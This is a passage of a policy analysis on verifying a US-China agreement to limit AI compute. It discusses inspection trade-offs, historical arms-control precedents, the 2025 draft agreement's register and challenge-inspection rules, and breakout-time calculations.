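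With the example's breakout times and 30-day periods, λ is about 0.107 for the United States and 0.033 for China. If G is five times S, an illustrative ratio, China would need a 48 percent chance each month of detecting an American project, while the United States would need a 14 percent chance of detecting a Chinese one.

The second condition limits openness. If inspections would reveal too many weaknesses, the monitoring country may prefer to exploit them, so the inspected country will refuse access. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both countries can arm.

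The interwar naval treaties fit this theory well. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft did need inspectors, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

In the 1990s, the office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes in Iraq also protected him personally. He obstructed inspections partly because the United States was trying to overthrow him, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons he no longer had. An AI developer or a government might likewise refuse access for reasons other than cheating.

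Much of this evidence is what officials said at the time, which makes it stronger than an explanation put together afterwards. The Soviet side is less well documented.

### Factories, data centres and cloud records

An inspector who counted working dies at SMIC would also learn its yield. One who watched CXMT make high-bandwidth memory could see which machines limited its output, and Washington could use that knowledge to aim its export controls. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a partial solution. At one production site, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without learning the design of permitted ones. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips, which are easy to recognize by their large memory, at the factory gate, but they would miss parts stored inside.

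Daley warns that the data-centre records that show whether a run is legal could also show how quickly a country can mobilize its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Scher and colleagues want chips in fewer places, partly because fewer sites are easier to "surveil and strike in a crisis". China's chips are more scattered than America's, and gathering them would make them easier to destroy.

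Cloud records could reveal customers' identities and the timing of a developer's experiments. A government could store these records and analyse them later with better AI. For this reason, technology that improves monitoring doesn't always make agreement easier, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues. Daley describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads to restricted access, the remaining uncertainty strengthens the deal's opponents, and they demand more intrusive checks.

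China would probably resist inspections more than the United States, as the more closed Soviet Union did during the Cold War. Outsiders already know much more about American data centres from permits and company reports. By contrast, Dodge and Hochberg argue that a country willing to cheat learns more from arms control than one that complies. That could happen with cloud records, but China has more to reveal about its chip stock, which is what Washington most needs to know.

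### Inspections in the 2025 draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have each country submit a register of its declared clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each government would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

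Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factories that make logic dies and memory through to installation. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists similar tracking among its checks, with companies documenting each transfer of components along the supply chain.

Declared sites would accept continuous checks, which could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, devices on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. If these methods couldn't provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

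The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in each country. But the agreement's governing council must approve each one by consensus, and the United States and China are its first members, so either government could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw because Washington is most uncertain about undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

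Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of exposing secrets and would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. They also recognize that different treatment could seem unfair.

### What has been tested

Some of the methods have long been used in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. Their use is good evidence that inspectors can monitor declared sites around the clock, but it is not evidence that inspectors can tell what a chip is computing.

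Checks on workloads are less mature. Scher and colleagues call research on AI verification "nascent". They think devices on chips are two to five years from being secure enough to deter a capable state that fears being caught, though weaker versions might take only months. Because current chips have limited security, the draft relies on on-site inspectors.

Daley describes research that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. The results suggest that engineers can separate at least some evidence of compliance from secrets, but don't show that a whole system would withstand a hostile state. Joint tests could begin before any treaty. Seismologists spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system, but AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

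### Identical rules or rules fitted to each country

Identical rules are easier to defend at home and don't require the two governments to agree on each other's breakout time. They can also serve different needs, since continuous checks at declared sites would mostly reassure China and challenge inspections would mostly reassure the United States.

Giving both countries the same number of inspections would still protect them unequally. At 20 challenge inspections a year, China could make about nine before its deadline in the example, and the United States about 43. A fairer rule would set the same chance of timely detection for both countries and let their inspection schedules differ. The United States would accept closer monitoring of workloads on American clusters, and China would accept a more thorough search for undeclared chips and memory plants.

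Changing the hardware could reduce the need for such close monitoring. Training currently needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model, so slower links could keep a cluster useful to customers but unfit for large training runs. If restoring the fast links took 60 days, the American breakout time would rise to 340 days and China's deadline would move from day 160 to day 220.

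Fitted rules are difficult because both sides must agree on the numbers. In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Other issues were unresolved, but Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Washington and Beijing would have even more to argue about, because the right schedule depends on disputed chip counts and on how well Huawei's chips perform.

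Any fitted schedule would also need regular revision. Under a proportional freeze with continuing efficiency research, breakout times after three years would be about 182 days for the United States and 198 for China. A 120-day response would leave 62 days to detect a U.S. breakout and 78 to detect a Chinese one, so the two countries would need nearly the same monitoring. If AI also halved the work before and after training, breakout would take 92 days for the United States and 108 for China, and a 120-day response would be too late even if detection were immediate.
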